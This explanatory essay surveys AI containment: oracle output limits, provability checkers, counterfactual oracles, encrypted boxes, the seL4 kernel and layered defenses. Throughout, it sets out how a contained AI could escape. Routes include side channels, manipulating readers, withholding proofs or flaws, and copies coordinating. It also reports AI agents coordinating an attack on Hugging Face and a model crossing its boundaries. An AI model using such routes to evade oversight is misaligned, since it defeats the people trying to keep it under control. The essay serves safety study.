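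Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but it may be incomplete or misleading. Anthropic had the full record of the Mythos 5 incident in July and still misjudged the model's motive. Its studies of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that the model's written reasoning differed from its internal state. Anthropic also could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in the model's training. METR wants companies to investigate how such motives arise, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder.

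Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that some kinds of misbehavior that appear only in particular circumstances may be harder to find than it expects. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned behavior in Mythos 5.2 is low, but he thinks companies still ultimately choose a new model's risk category based on "vibes".

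Training can therefore make premise 4 less likely without showing that it is false. A laboratory that chose Mythos 5.2 over Mythos 5 could reasonably expect fewer attempts to cross its boundaries, but it would still have good reason to keep them, because it could not tell in advance which unusual task might bring the old behavior back.

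## Restricting what the system may say

A laboratory that cannot determine its oracle's goals can still restrict its outputs. The battery oracle writes paragraphs, and a paragraph can contain a persuasive argument or a recipe with a hidden drawback. If the oracle could output only "yes" or "no", the designers could consider both answers in advance, though they might still misjudge what each would lead people to do. But the chemist would learn much less from each answer, so the main dispute about these defenses is how useful an oracle remains under them.

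### From free answers to one bit

In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, Alice keeps narrowing what an AI may output while Bob keeps objecting. Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that this is safe only if its builders succeed in giving it the goal of answering questions and nothing else. He adds that the restriction offers little protection if people ask the AI to write the program for another AI that acts in the world, and then run it.

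Alice moves the computer to a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link to Earth. Bob says the chamber gives off radio waves that depend on the currents in the computer's transistors, which creates a side channel. Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware. Bob replies that the AI could manipulate the person who reads its answers. When Alice decides not to tell it about people either, Bob suggests that it could work out a great deal from its own code.

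Alice then limits the answer to a few bits, each a choice between two possibilities. The AI could still send information by choosing when to answer, so she fixes the time as well. A few bits are too few for a persuasive essay but enough to answer an important question. Alice would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob asks how she could trust the reply. She could not check it, and an AI with bad goals could name whichever policy was more likely to lead to another hostile AI.

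Alice's last design, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, accepts only questions whose answers a machine can check. People choose a mathematical statement in advance, and the AI looks for a proof of it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms for nearly all ordinary mathematics. The AI passes its proof to a checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not, and then thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that the design might work, but he calls it useless.

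### What a 1 guarantees

If the checker works and the axioms are consistent, people can trust a 1 whatever the AI's goals are, because no amount of intelligence can produce a valid proof of a statement that has none. A 0 is less reliable, since it could mean that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it found one and withheld it. An AI with bad goals could therefore influence people by withholding proofs, especially if they chose each question based on the last answer. They can remove most of this influence by fixing the whole list of questions beforehand, but then they cannot follow up on anything they learn.

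The checker itself has to be free of serious mistakes. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010), which proposed a similar scheme, one participant said that bug-free proof checkers already existed. Another estimated that even very good code contained about one error per 10,000 lines.

Events in July 2026 supported the second view. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), describes a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Someone had produced it with AI assistance, and it passed both Lean's own checker and a week-old version of an independent one, which had unrelated flaws. Lean's developers released a fix for their checker an hour after receiving a report.

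Lean's developers recommend checking important proofs with several independent programs, on the theory that they will not share a mistake. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that this worked well for years, until AI models became very good at finding such mistakes. He therefore wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. He says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean unless asked to.

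In Alice's design, a flaw like the one in July would let the AI send a 1 for a false statement, but the AI could still send only one bit. A flaw that let the AI take over the checker's computer would be far worse. However, the checker is a small program with one fixed job, so it is much easier to secure than the machine that runs the AI.

People also have to put their question into formal language correctly. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, study AI systems that translate ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. They argue that resolving every ambiguity in such writing is harder than any problem an algorithm can solve, and they give examples of Lean accepting a proof that did not match the original text. The provability oracle avoids much of this difficulty because only the statement has to be translated correctly, and experts can agree on the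 wording of a famous problem before anyone looks for a proof. The chemist would have more trouble, because nobody knows how to write "this electrolyte will not cause serious harm" in the language of set theory.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Alice's example of a question for the oracle is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. Alice replies that the oracle could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob thinks it would speed up the mathematics of safe AI, as MIRI practices it, by perhaps a week or a month, because MIRI's researchers seldom know exactly which theorem they want, and most of their work is thinking up the theorems.

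On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*) and came without a conventional paper. A written version took up more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

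A day later, the Lean community announced "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The check was close to the one Alice describes. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) explains that the community used a statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's shared library, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. Dozens of people built the code independently and got identical files.

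When KIberblick reported this, nobody had yet understood the proof, so mathematicians knew little more than they would have learned from the provability oracle. That makes Alice's own example an unusually direct test of Bob's verdict, and he was largely right. The single bit had little value because, as Williams points out, mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers and books had already explored what would follow from it. Those consequences are now proven, as most people expected. Mathematicians hope to find new methods in the proof, but Alice's design would keep the proof in the box.

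The proof also came from a much freer exchange than Alice's design permits. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts. Someone who could only submit a statement and receive a 1 or a 0 could not have guided it this way. But guidance is not always necessary. Torres also mentions that most of the mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own, although mathematicians already had a conventional proof.

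"Useless" is still too strong as a general verdict. Bob's complaint is that people rarely know in advance which theorem they need, but software engineers often do. They might want to know that a program never changes memory outside its own area. If the checker outputs 1, they can rely on that without reading the proof. An oracle that settled thousands of such questions would be valuable, even if it did not save the world in Bob's sense.

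Alice tries to make the design more useful by letting the oracle suggest theorems, or the outline of a new kind of AI together with a proof about it. Bob objects that she has given it a rich output channel again. The outline might contain a trap that the theorem does not cover, and the proof would still be valid.

### How small answers add up

People who can ask only yes-or-no questions will want to ask many of them, and 1,000 answers can carry up to 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text. The questions determine how many of those bits the AI controls. If people ask it to choose between policies, it controls all 1,000. The provability oracle cannot send a 1 for a statement it is unable to prove. If it can prove 400 of the 1,000 statements, it controls at most 400 bits, and it has to withhold proofs to use them.

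Christiano's 2010 proposal uses the same arithmetic to people's advantage. He imagines a brilliant genie that wants to destroy civilization but cares even more about its own fate. Its owner can either destroy it or release it into another world where it can't harm people. The owner keeps the genie in a bottle with a filter that checks its messages, and can summon as many new genies as needed.

Suppose the owner wants a proof of some theorem. Letting any valid proof through the filter would be dangerous, because it could also contain a hidden threat or an attempt at manipulation. The filter therefore reports only whether the genie supplied a valid proof, always after exactly ten minutes. The owner releases the genie if it succeeded and destroys it if it did not.

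The owner can still recover a whole proof this way. The first genie has to find a proof one bit long, the next a proof two bits long, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If the genie fails, the proof must begin with 1, and the owner moves on to the second bit. The whole procedure takes about two questions per bit of the proof. It gives the owner the shortest proof the genies could find and, among those of equal length, the one that comes first in numerical order. If every genie did its best, none of them influenced which proof the owner received.

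The method is extremely slow. If the lines of Alpöge's proof average 40 characters, a proof of that length would take about 11 billion questions, or 200,000 years at ten minutes each. Christiano also describes a faster version, in which half the questions find the proof's length by binary search and the other half add random conditions until only one proof satisfies them all. The filter can then let that proof through, because the genie has no other message to choose. A proof as long as Alpöge's would then take about 65 questions, or 11 hours. Both figures assume that a genie can find a proof in ten minutes.

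The same idea could help with the recipes from the battery laboratory. When eight electrolytes meet the chemist's requirements, the oracle can choose one for its side effects. If a computer could check the requirements, she could demand the first qualifying recipe in alphabetical order, which would leave the oracle no choice. This would not protect her if a typical qualifying recipe was dangerous. Christiano gives the example of a world in which almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity.

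Christiano later added a note to the proposal: "This scheme doesn't work at all." The problem is that genies could cooperate by pretending to find nothing, and if enough did, they could steer the search away from the harmless proof and towards one that carried their message. Each genie that did this would be destroyed, and Christiano had argued that none would accept that for the sake of the others. Commenters replied that genies that reason alike can predict each other's choices without communicating, and that each might commit to a joint plan before it knew whether it would be one of those destroyed.

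The scheme needs an AI that values its immediate reward above anything that could happen later. For example, it might care only about whether somebody presses its reward button before its punishment button. Christiano thought this goal would be far easier to build in than a concern for human welfare. But reliably giving an AI a chosen goal would already solve a large part of the problem that boxes exist to manage.

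During the Hugging Face attack, some OpenAI agents risked their own runs to help others, which is some evidence that AI systems can make such sacrifices. But many of them thought they had little left to lose, and they could exchange messages, while the genies would have to coordinate only by predicting each other's behavior. Still, designers should not assume that each copy of an AI will look after only itself.

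### Choosing from a fixed list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents two designs meant to make an oracle safe even if it is arbitrarily intelligent and the box is its only restraint. The paper assumes that at least one possible message would get the oracle released, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that could say anything would therefore send that message.

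A *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose an answer o from a fixed list of m answers. People draw up the list and leave out anything they think could lead to an escape. One answer carries at most log₂(m) bits, however long the entries are. The oracle picks the answer with the highest expected reward R(o), counting only the reward for the current question.

Suppose the chemist has 32 electrolytes that she already considers safe to make, and asks the oracle which will last longest. Its answer carries five bits. A natural reward depends on r(o), the rank of the chosen electrolyte:

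R(o) = (m − r(o)) / (m − 1)

The oracle earns 1 for choosing the best electrolyte and 0 for choosing the worst. This formula works well for one of the paper's other examples, a list of company shares, because market prices show how all of them performed. But the chemist would have to test all 32 electrolytes to rank the oracle's choice, and then she would not need the oracle. For cases like hers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest testing only the oracle's choice and another picked at random, which would take two tests instead of 32, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice performs.

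Some questions are unsafe even with a short list, because giving an answer can make it true. If the oracle names a company and investors believe it, the share price may rise for that reason alone. The oracle could then earn its reward by naming whichever company it could most easily push to the top. The best questions have the same correct answer whether or not anyone hears it. The chemist's question is one of these, because an oracle's recommendation does not change how long an electrolyte lasts.

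Answers that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If nobody can score the first half before seeing the second, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and collect its reward after the message gets them both released. If the first half can be checked on its own, the designers can prevent this by checking it, rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before they start the second.

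The design also cannot return an answer that people have not thought of. The chemist would learn which of her 32 electrolytes to try first, but the system could not suggest a 33rd. She could add untested recipes to the list, but then she could no longer say that every entry was safe.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The *counterfactual oracle* can give answers of any length. Its designers remove the incentive to influence readers by rewarding it only when there are none. Before each question, they arrange for a hiding event E to occur with a small probability e. If E occurs, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits until the true value F is known, compares it with the oracle's answer o and gives the oracle a score S(F, o). If E does not occur, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. With I equal to 1 when E occurs and 0 otherwise,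 the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

and the expected reward is

e × (expected score when hidden) + (1 − e) × 0

The score must be a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the value it expects. One such rule is −(F − o)², a penalty equal to the square of the error. The oracle does best by giving the value of F it expects in a world where nobody reads its answer.

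Suppose that e = 0.01 and that scores run from 0 to 100. The oracle is considering an accurate forecast and a message that would certainly persuade the chemist to connect it to a network:

| Answer | Reward if hidden (1% of cases) | Reward if read (99% of cases) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecast | 90 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Persuasive message | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |

The persuasive message would succeed 99 times in 100, but the oracle would get no reward when it did, so it does better to give the accurate forecast. Because the oracle has to answer before it knows whether E will occur, the chemist nearly always gets to read that forecast. The accurate forecast is the better answer for any value of e above zero.

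The forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them, so they can be wrong when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for those that people read.

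An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its answers would have predicted 10.5 for that company, because a prediction of 10.5 produces a profit of 10.5. It would have achieved perfect accuracy by changing the company's profit. The counterfactual oracle gives up this kind of accuracy to remove the motive for influencing people. The chemist would lose little, since her electrolytes behave the same way whatever anyone predicts.

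The design requires an automatic scorer that cannot be manipulated and an oracle that pursues the reward its designers defined. The reward for answers that people read must also stay at zero. This conflicts with a common way of training language models, in which people read and rate a model's answers, then use the ratings to change the model. If the laboratory later trained its oracle on the answers the chemist liked best, it would again reward the oracle for influencing readers.

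The hiding event must be outside the oracle's control, and the answer must stay hidden. The design fails if an engineer looks up hidden answers in a log file, or if a chemist who loses the first oracle's answer asks a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict that she would do this, and its answer would then describe a world in which she had read the second oracle's reply. At e = 0.01, the laboratory therefore has to give up about one answer in a hundred permanently.

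The scheme assumes that copies of the oracle do not work for each other's benefit. An oracle gains nothing from manipulating the chemist if it cares only about its own score for the current question. If it also cared about the scores of later copies, it could manipulate her through its answer to get them higher rewards. Christiano's scheme using genies needed the same assumption.

The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only on hidden answers. If it needed 1,000 scored answers to become useful, the laboratory would have to ask about 100,000 questions at e = 0.01. Developers could hide far more of the answers during training, when nobody needs to read them. A harder limitation is that the automatic system must find the true value without human help. It could measure how long a known electrolyte lasts, but to score a new recipe it would have to mix the ingredients itself, and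 the oracle could then affect the world through the mixing machine.

### Computing on encrypted data

All of these designs assume that the AI can affect the world only through its answers. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes a way to secure the rest of the box without listing every side channel. The method uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

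A simple version works for addition. Suppose the chemist wants an assistant to add 20 and 30 without learning either number. She adds a secret random number to each, say 417 and 268, and hands over 437 and 298. The assistant returns 735, and she subtracts both secret numbers to get 50. *Fully* homomorphic encryption extends this to every computation, so a computer can run an entire program in encrypted form. The program, its data and its results all look like random numbers to anyone without the key.

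In the proposal, operators encrypt the AI together with everything it needs to know, run it, and leave its output encrypted. A test program, also encrypted, then examines the output. The operators decrypt a single bit showing whether the output passed, and decrypt more only if it did.

The mathematics guarantees that running the AI has no effect that anyone could detect with a realistic amount of computing. If the AI could make the computer emit a radio signal that a harmless program of the same length would not produce, an outsider could use the signal to tell which of the two encrypted programs was running, which would break the encryption. If the encryption is sound, no such signal exists. The same reasoning covers heat, power use and effects nobody has thought of. An encrypted AI should not be able to use Rowhammer deliberately either, because it cannot control which memory rows the real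 computer uses.

Of the methods for boxing an AI, homomorphic encryption comes closest to the chemists' rule that no chemical reaction turns lead into gold, because it rules out a whole class of routes at once. But it rests on the unproven assumption that certain lattice problems are too hard to solve. The attack on HAWK, which also relied on lattices, does not apply to homomorphic encryption, but it is a reason not to treat expert confidence in a cryptographic design as certainty.

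The guarantee also does not cover the key. A computer that decrypts something with the key may leak it through a side channel, so the operators have to keep that computer well away from the AI's machine. Christiano suggested quantum computers as further protection for anyone exceptionally worried about such leaks. The person who holds the key can decrypt the AI at any time, without waiting for the test. Operators could split the key so that several people have to agree to use it, which protects against one careless or dishonest person but not against a decision they all get wrong.

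Encryption stops protecting the operators once they decrypt the output, so their safety then depends on the test. Christiano's first example was to have a dangerous AI write a safe one and let an automatic test certify the result. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that proof methods could help trusted programmers keep an AI safe while it improves itself, but the same methods would not be strong enough to verify a finished AI from a hostile superintelligence. He thought people were very unlikely to learn how to verify such an AI before they could build a safe one directly. Christiano conceded that certification was probably very difficult, but he considered the encrypted box useful for any problem with a single answer that a computer can check.

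Encrypted computing takes an estimated 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much work as ordinary computing. A question that takes an AI one minute would take nearly 17 hours at the low end and almost two years at the high end. An encrypted version of the $100,000 search that found HAWK's weakness would cost at least $100 million. With several breakthroughs, special-purpose chips might eventually reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100 times, but a company that paid even ten times as much as its competitors for computing would struggle to keep up with them.

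Secure multi-party computation, a method from the 1980s, could be much faster. It splits the program and its data among three or more computers so that each computer's share looks random, and its secrecy does not depend on any problem being hard to solve. In a small demonstration with a simulated grid of cells, it ran only about three times slower than normal. But the computers have to exchange messages throughout the calculation, and they should be far apart because they must not leak their shares to each other. A signal takes 3.3 millionths of a second to travel one kilometer, so a program with a billion steps that each had to wait for a message to travel that far would spend nearly an hour waiting. An ordinary processor could finish the same steps in about a second.

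## Removing flaws and adding layers

Encrypted computing would close whole classes of side channels, but few laboratories could afford it, so most boxes will run on ordinary machines. Their designers can remove as many flaws as possible and put up several barriers, so that an AI gains little by getting past one.

### A kernel with a proof

In *formal verification*, people prove mathematically that a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. The best-known example is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. It does only the jobs that need full control of the computer, such as dividing memory among programs, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs.

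According to the seL4 project, machine-checked proofs show that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some versions, another proof extends this to the compiled machine code. Other proofs show that a program running on seL4 cannot change or learn data without permission, or interfere with other programs' use of the machine. These proofs don't depend on what the program is trying to do, so they would also apply to a hostile AI.

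The guarantees hold only if people set the system up correctly. If they give the AI's program permission to write to the memory of the program that guards the exit, the kernel will allow it.

Since completing the first proof in 2009, the project has found no case in which the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code failed to meet their specification. It has found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs don't cover. This record is good evidence that the proofs are sound, but it also suggests that an attacker would look for flaws in the unverified code.

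### Where the proof stops

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Four of them matter most for a box:

- The hardware behaves as the proof's model predicts. Rowhammer breaks this assumption.
- About 340 lines of low-level code (in the Arm version) and 1,200 lines of startup code contain no mistakes.
- Any device that can write directly to memory behaves properly.
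- The model includes every channel that could carry secrets out. The project acknowledges that it does not. The proof covers channels that store data inside the kernel, but not timing.

A program on seL4 might therefore still be able to use the kind of timing channel Lampson described. Kernel developers cannot always prevent this, because some processors have no command that clears all the internal state through which one program can affect another's speed.

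The assumption about devices makes it difficult to run a large AI on seL4. Graphics processors read and write memory directly, so the guarantee would hold only if somebody also verified the software that controls them. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that these processors have very complicated firmware and lack the protections of ordinary processors. AI servers also use many processor cores, and the seL4 project has found defects in its unverified multicore version. The kernel would be more useful on a small computer placed between the AI's machine and the outside world.

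A proof still helps a great deal because reviewers can check a short list of assumptions instead of every line. But some of those assumptions will always concern the physical world, and people have to test them in other ways.

### Why no program can recognize all harmful programs

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no method can reliably contain every possible program, which seems to threaten the whole approach. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and delete the laboratory's files if it finds one. The program is harmless because the theorem is true, but nobody could be certain it was harmless until the theorem was proved in the 1990s.

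Suppose someone had written a perfect harm checker, which could read any program and correctly determine whether running it would cause harm. Anyone could use it to find out whether a harmless calculation ever finishes. They would give the checker a program that does the calculation and then something harmful. That program causes harm only if the calculation finishes, so the checker's answer would settle the question. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every calculation whether it finishes, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

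This result does not prevent people from proving things about a particular system. A checker can also be useful if it approves only the programs it can prove safe, even if it rejects many harmless ones. People can also confine a program without predicting what it will do. For example, the seL4 proofs are about the kernel, so they hold whether or not the program running on it ever stops.

The argument also has little to do with intelligence, since the program in the Fermat example is very simple. It applies to all software, and people have confined ordinary software with some success for decades. A bigger obstacle in practice is that nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough to prove much about it.

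### How AI has changed the cost of proofs

Proofs used to take far too much work to be practical for most software. The original seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At that rate, proving the roughly 40 million lines of Linux would take about 90,000 person-years.

AI has made proofs much easier to write. In a June presentation, the project behind the Lean proof language reported that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean (Lean, 2026). Working on its own, the AI had also gotten the new code to pass zlib's tests and proved it correct. The theorem in the presentation is that compressing and then decompressing any data within a size limit returns the original data.

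Operating systems have been harder. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) tested two reasoning models on a theorem from seL4. Both identified its source, but neither could correctly use the specialized command that the proof needed. The paper's system combined a model trained for such proofs with a rule-based program that repaired the model's mistakes. The two reasoning models' failures may already be out of date, since Anthropic announced in September that Claude had written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

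AI can write the proof of a theorem like the one about zlib, but people still have to decide what to prove. That theorem is about files that the program compressed itself, so people have to notice that they need a second theorem about what happens when someone opens a file that an attacker built.

A program can also fail because of a flaw in the software it runs on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing the verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that 105 million test runs exposed two bugs, both outside the verified code. With seL4, too, the verified part held up and the defects were in the code around it.

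The proof checker might be wrong too. Two months after Lean accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 to get a very short "proof" of the theorem past the checker. The seL4 project, which uses a different proof system, Isabelle/HOL, considers the assumptions behind its proofs much more likely to cause problems than a mistake in the checker. That is reasonable when honest people write the proofs, because they would hit such a mistake only by accident, but an AI with bad goals might look for one.

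### Machines small enough to check

The practitioner in the 2022 dispute recommended machines with fixed code, very few kinds of input and redundant hardware. With fixed code, no update can introduce a new bug, and limiting the inputs makes it practical to check every case. For example, the battery laboratory could connect its oracle to a small device that accepted one number from 1 to 32 each day, displayed it and rejected everything else.

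Redundancy protects against random faults. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, mentions that space missions often carry two or three computers for the same job. If two computers disagree, their operators know that one is wrong but not which. Three can vote. If each computer gives a wrong output with probability p, and their faults are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

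3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.001, the chance of two random faults is about three in a million, over 300 times lower than the chance of a fault in a single computer. But if all three computers run the same program, a mistake in that program affects them all. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of such a mistake would be about 33 times larger than the chance of two random faults.

Having different people write each program helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and several students got them wrong.

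Small, fixed machines suit tasks for which people can specify the right output for every input. Such a machine can limit an oracle to one answer a day, release the answer at a fixed time, compare two numbers or check a proof. It can also cut the AI's power when a timer runs out, without needing any information from the AI.

It cannot run a large AI or keep up with new kinds of attack. It also cannot judge whether a paragraph is manipulative or whether an electrolyte will cause harm in ten years, because nobody can write down exact rules for either judgment.

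Turchin suggests applying a form of voting to the AI itself. Operators would give the same task to several differently built AI systems, and a simpler program would raise an alarm if one answer differed greatly from the others. This should work well for questions with one correct answer. It would help the chemist less, because three honest systems might recommend three different electrolytes. They might also agree on a bad one if they had learned the same mistake from similar data.

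### Finding flaws before the AI does

Most of the software in a box is too large to verify in full, but its operators can use other AI systems to search it for flaws before they put a powerful AI inside. This can work well for software that people have already examined closely. Claude Mythos Preview searched curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and found one confirmed low-severity vulnerability and about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms, according to the maintainer's account in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026).

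Elsewhere, people repair flaws much more slowly than AI finds them. Anthropic said in April that over 99 percent of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. By November 2, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or 12 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the April figure also covers flaws Anthropic had not yet reported. The fixes amount to 1.7 percent of all 37,966 candidates, though some candidates are not real flaws.

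Over the year, maintainers fixed an average of about 52 flaws a month. At that rate, the remaining 4,458 would take about seven years. The real rate is probably higher, because maintainers have had little time to deal with the many recent reports. But new reports arrived about eight times as fast as fixes, so the backlog was still growing.

People are also the bottleneck before reports reach maintainers. Anthropic pays six outside firms to check findings and describes this human review as the slowest step. Those firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were already known, but many were waiting because nobody had time to report them. Duplicates add to the work. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its published totals in November after discovering that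 many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

Even a finished fix does not protect a machine until somebody installs it. The 18-year-old firmware flaw in EDK II shows how long this can take. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) and The Hacker News give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Google finds the flaw |
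| Early September | Anthropic finds it independently |
| October 15 | The EDK II project adds the fix to its code |
| October 22 | The project publishes a warning |
| November 11–13 | Dates of the server maker HPE's corrected firmware |
| December 1 | Updates for other machines are still arriving |

The fix took about five months from the first discovery, and HPE's firmware took almost another month. Anthropic expected the whole process to take months longer. The period after October 22 was the most dangerous, because anyone could read about the flaw while most machines still had it. AI makes such periods riskier, since Mythos Preview can also build exploits for flaws that are public but not yet widely patched.

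The operators of a box can maintain better security than the average server owner. They choose their own hardware, and they can keep the AI switched off until a fix appears and install it the same day. They can also remove parts they do not need, an idea Turchin borrows from chemical engineering, where a 1978 article was titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". For example, a box that starts from its own disk does not need network startup, and switching that feature off makes the EDK II flaw harmless.

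They also have to decide which AI should search for flaws. An older model may miss flaws that the new one would find. The new model would be the best judge of what it could find, but if its goals were bad, it could report many flaws and withhold one. A strong model from another company avoids that risk and would miss fewer flaws than an older model, although models trained on similar text may miss the same ones.

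### What a container has to do

Since some flaws will remain, a box needs other safeguards besides strong barriers. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues listed six requirements for an AI container. It should block unintended channels, make tests reproducible, keep separate tests from communicating, protect log files, keep tripwires working and allow a clean reset.

Events in 2026 showed why the last two matter. OpenAI's agents could organize their attack on Hugging Face because their tests were not fully separated. Reproducible tests would let researchers rerun an AI on the same inputs, with extra instruments attached, and see exactly the same behavior. Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents were useful but not reproducible, since the same model could behave differently each time.

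Erasing the disk doesn't fully reset the system because firmware survives, so the AI must never be able to rewrite the firmware. Babcock and colleagues also wanted to keep the AI from examining its tripwires in detail, since an AI that knew exactly what set them off could avoid them.

In 2016, they knew of no software that met all six requirements, but they believed people could build it, mostly from existing parts. They sorted the possible measures by how much of a burden each would impose. An off-switch within easy reach imposes almost none and counts as "light" containment. Restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers is "heavy", because it makes the AI much less useful.

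Restrictions that make work harder can also make a system less safe, because developers may connect an isolated computer to something else just to get around a technical problem. In their later paper, Babcock and colleagues worried that a researcher who ran into a limitation might disable something essential to security. A looser box may therefore protect its users better than a strict one that they keep bypassing.

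### Several barriers and four levels

Babcock and colleagues recommend *defense in depth*, in which several barriers overlap, because any single part may contain an undiscovered flaw. An AI might have to break out of a sandbox, then a virtual machine, then the real computer's operating system, and finally an isolated network. It cannot attack an outer barrier until it has broken the inner ones.

Adding layers gives the operators time. Suppose an AI can break through four barriers in a row, but the operators have an even chance of noticing each break and shutting the AI down before it breaks the next one. They have three chances to stop it, so it escapes only one time in eight. Babcock and colleagues would put the alarms in the outer layers, where the AI would have more trouble finding and disabling them.

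Turchin compares AI containment to the safety systems of a nuclear power plant, and describes four levels for each:

| Level | Nuclear plant | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reactor design that limits a runaway reaction | An AI designed to fail safely |
| 2 | Emergency rods that stop the reaction | Limits on its abilities, and automatic shutdown if it turns against its operators |
| 3 | Backup systems that work in a damaged reactor | Isolation from the outside world |
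| 4 | A containment building, and distance from cities | Ways to stop an AI that has escaped |

In this comparison, the box is only the third level. The first two levels are supposed to stop most accidents, so a designer, like a nuclear engineer, should hope never to need the third.

The Chernobyl reactor lacked a containment building and some of the self-limiting features of other designs. The tips of its emergency rods also briefly strengthened the reaction, which contributed to the disaster. Safety equipment for AI could make things worse too. A monitoring program often has more access to a computer than the program it monitors, so a flaw in the monitor could give an AI more power than it would have had without the monitor.

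If each of four levels fails 10 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Turchin thinks this is enough if people use a powerful AI rarely. With a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster each time, they could ask it 1,000 questions and still have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. With 100,000 questions, they would have almost no chance of avoiding it. Turchin expects such a system to work fairly well against an AI of human ability, but not against a superintelligence.

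### Faults that defeat several barriers at once

The multiplication is valid only if one failure makes the others no more likely. Turchin's advice is to build barriers that work in different ways and act at different stages of an accident. Even then, they may depend on something in common. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded nearly all of the plant's emergency generators. The barriers around an AI can have similar weaknesses:

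| Fault | What it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Flipped bits in memory | The sandbox, virtual machine and operating system on that computer |
| A flaw in the firmware | Protections that start after the firmware has run |
| A stolen administrator's password | Every barrier and alarm that accepts it |
| A service that several AIs share | The separation between them |

Designers can reduce these risks by using different hardware for different barriers and giving nobody a password that works on all of them. The small device between the oracle and the outside world should therefore be a separate computer. If it were a program on the AI's own machine, a single memory flaw could defeat both.

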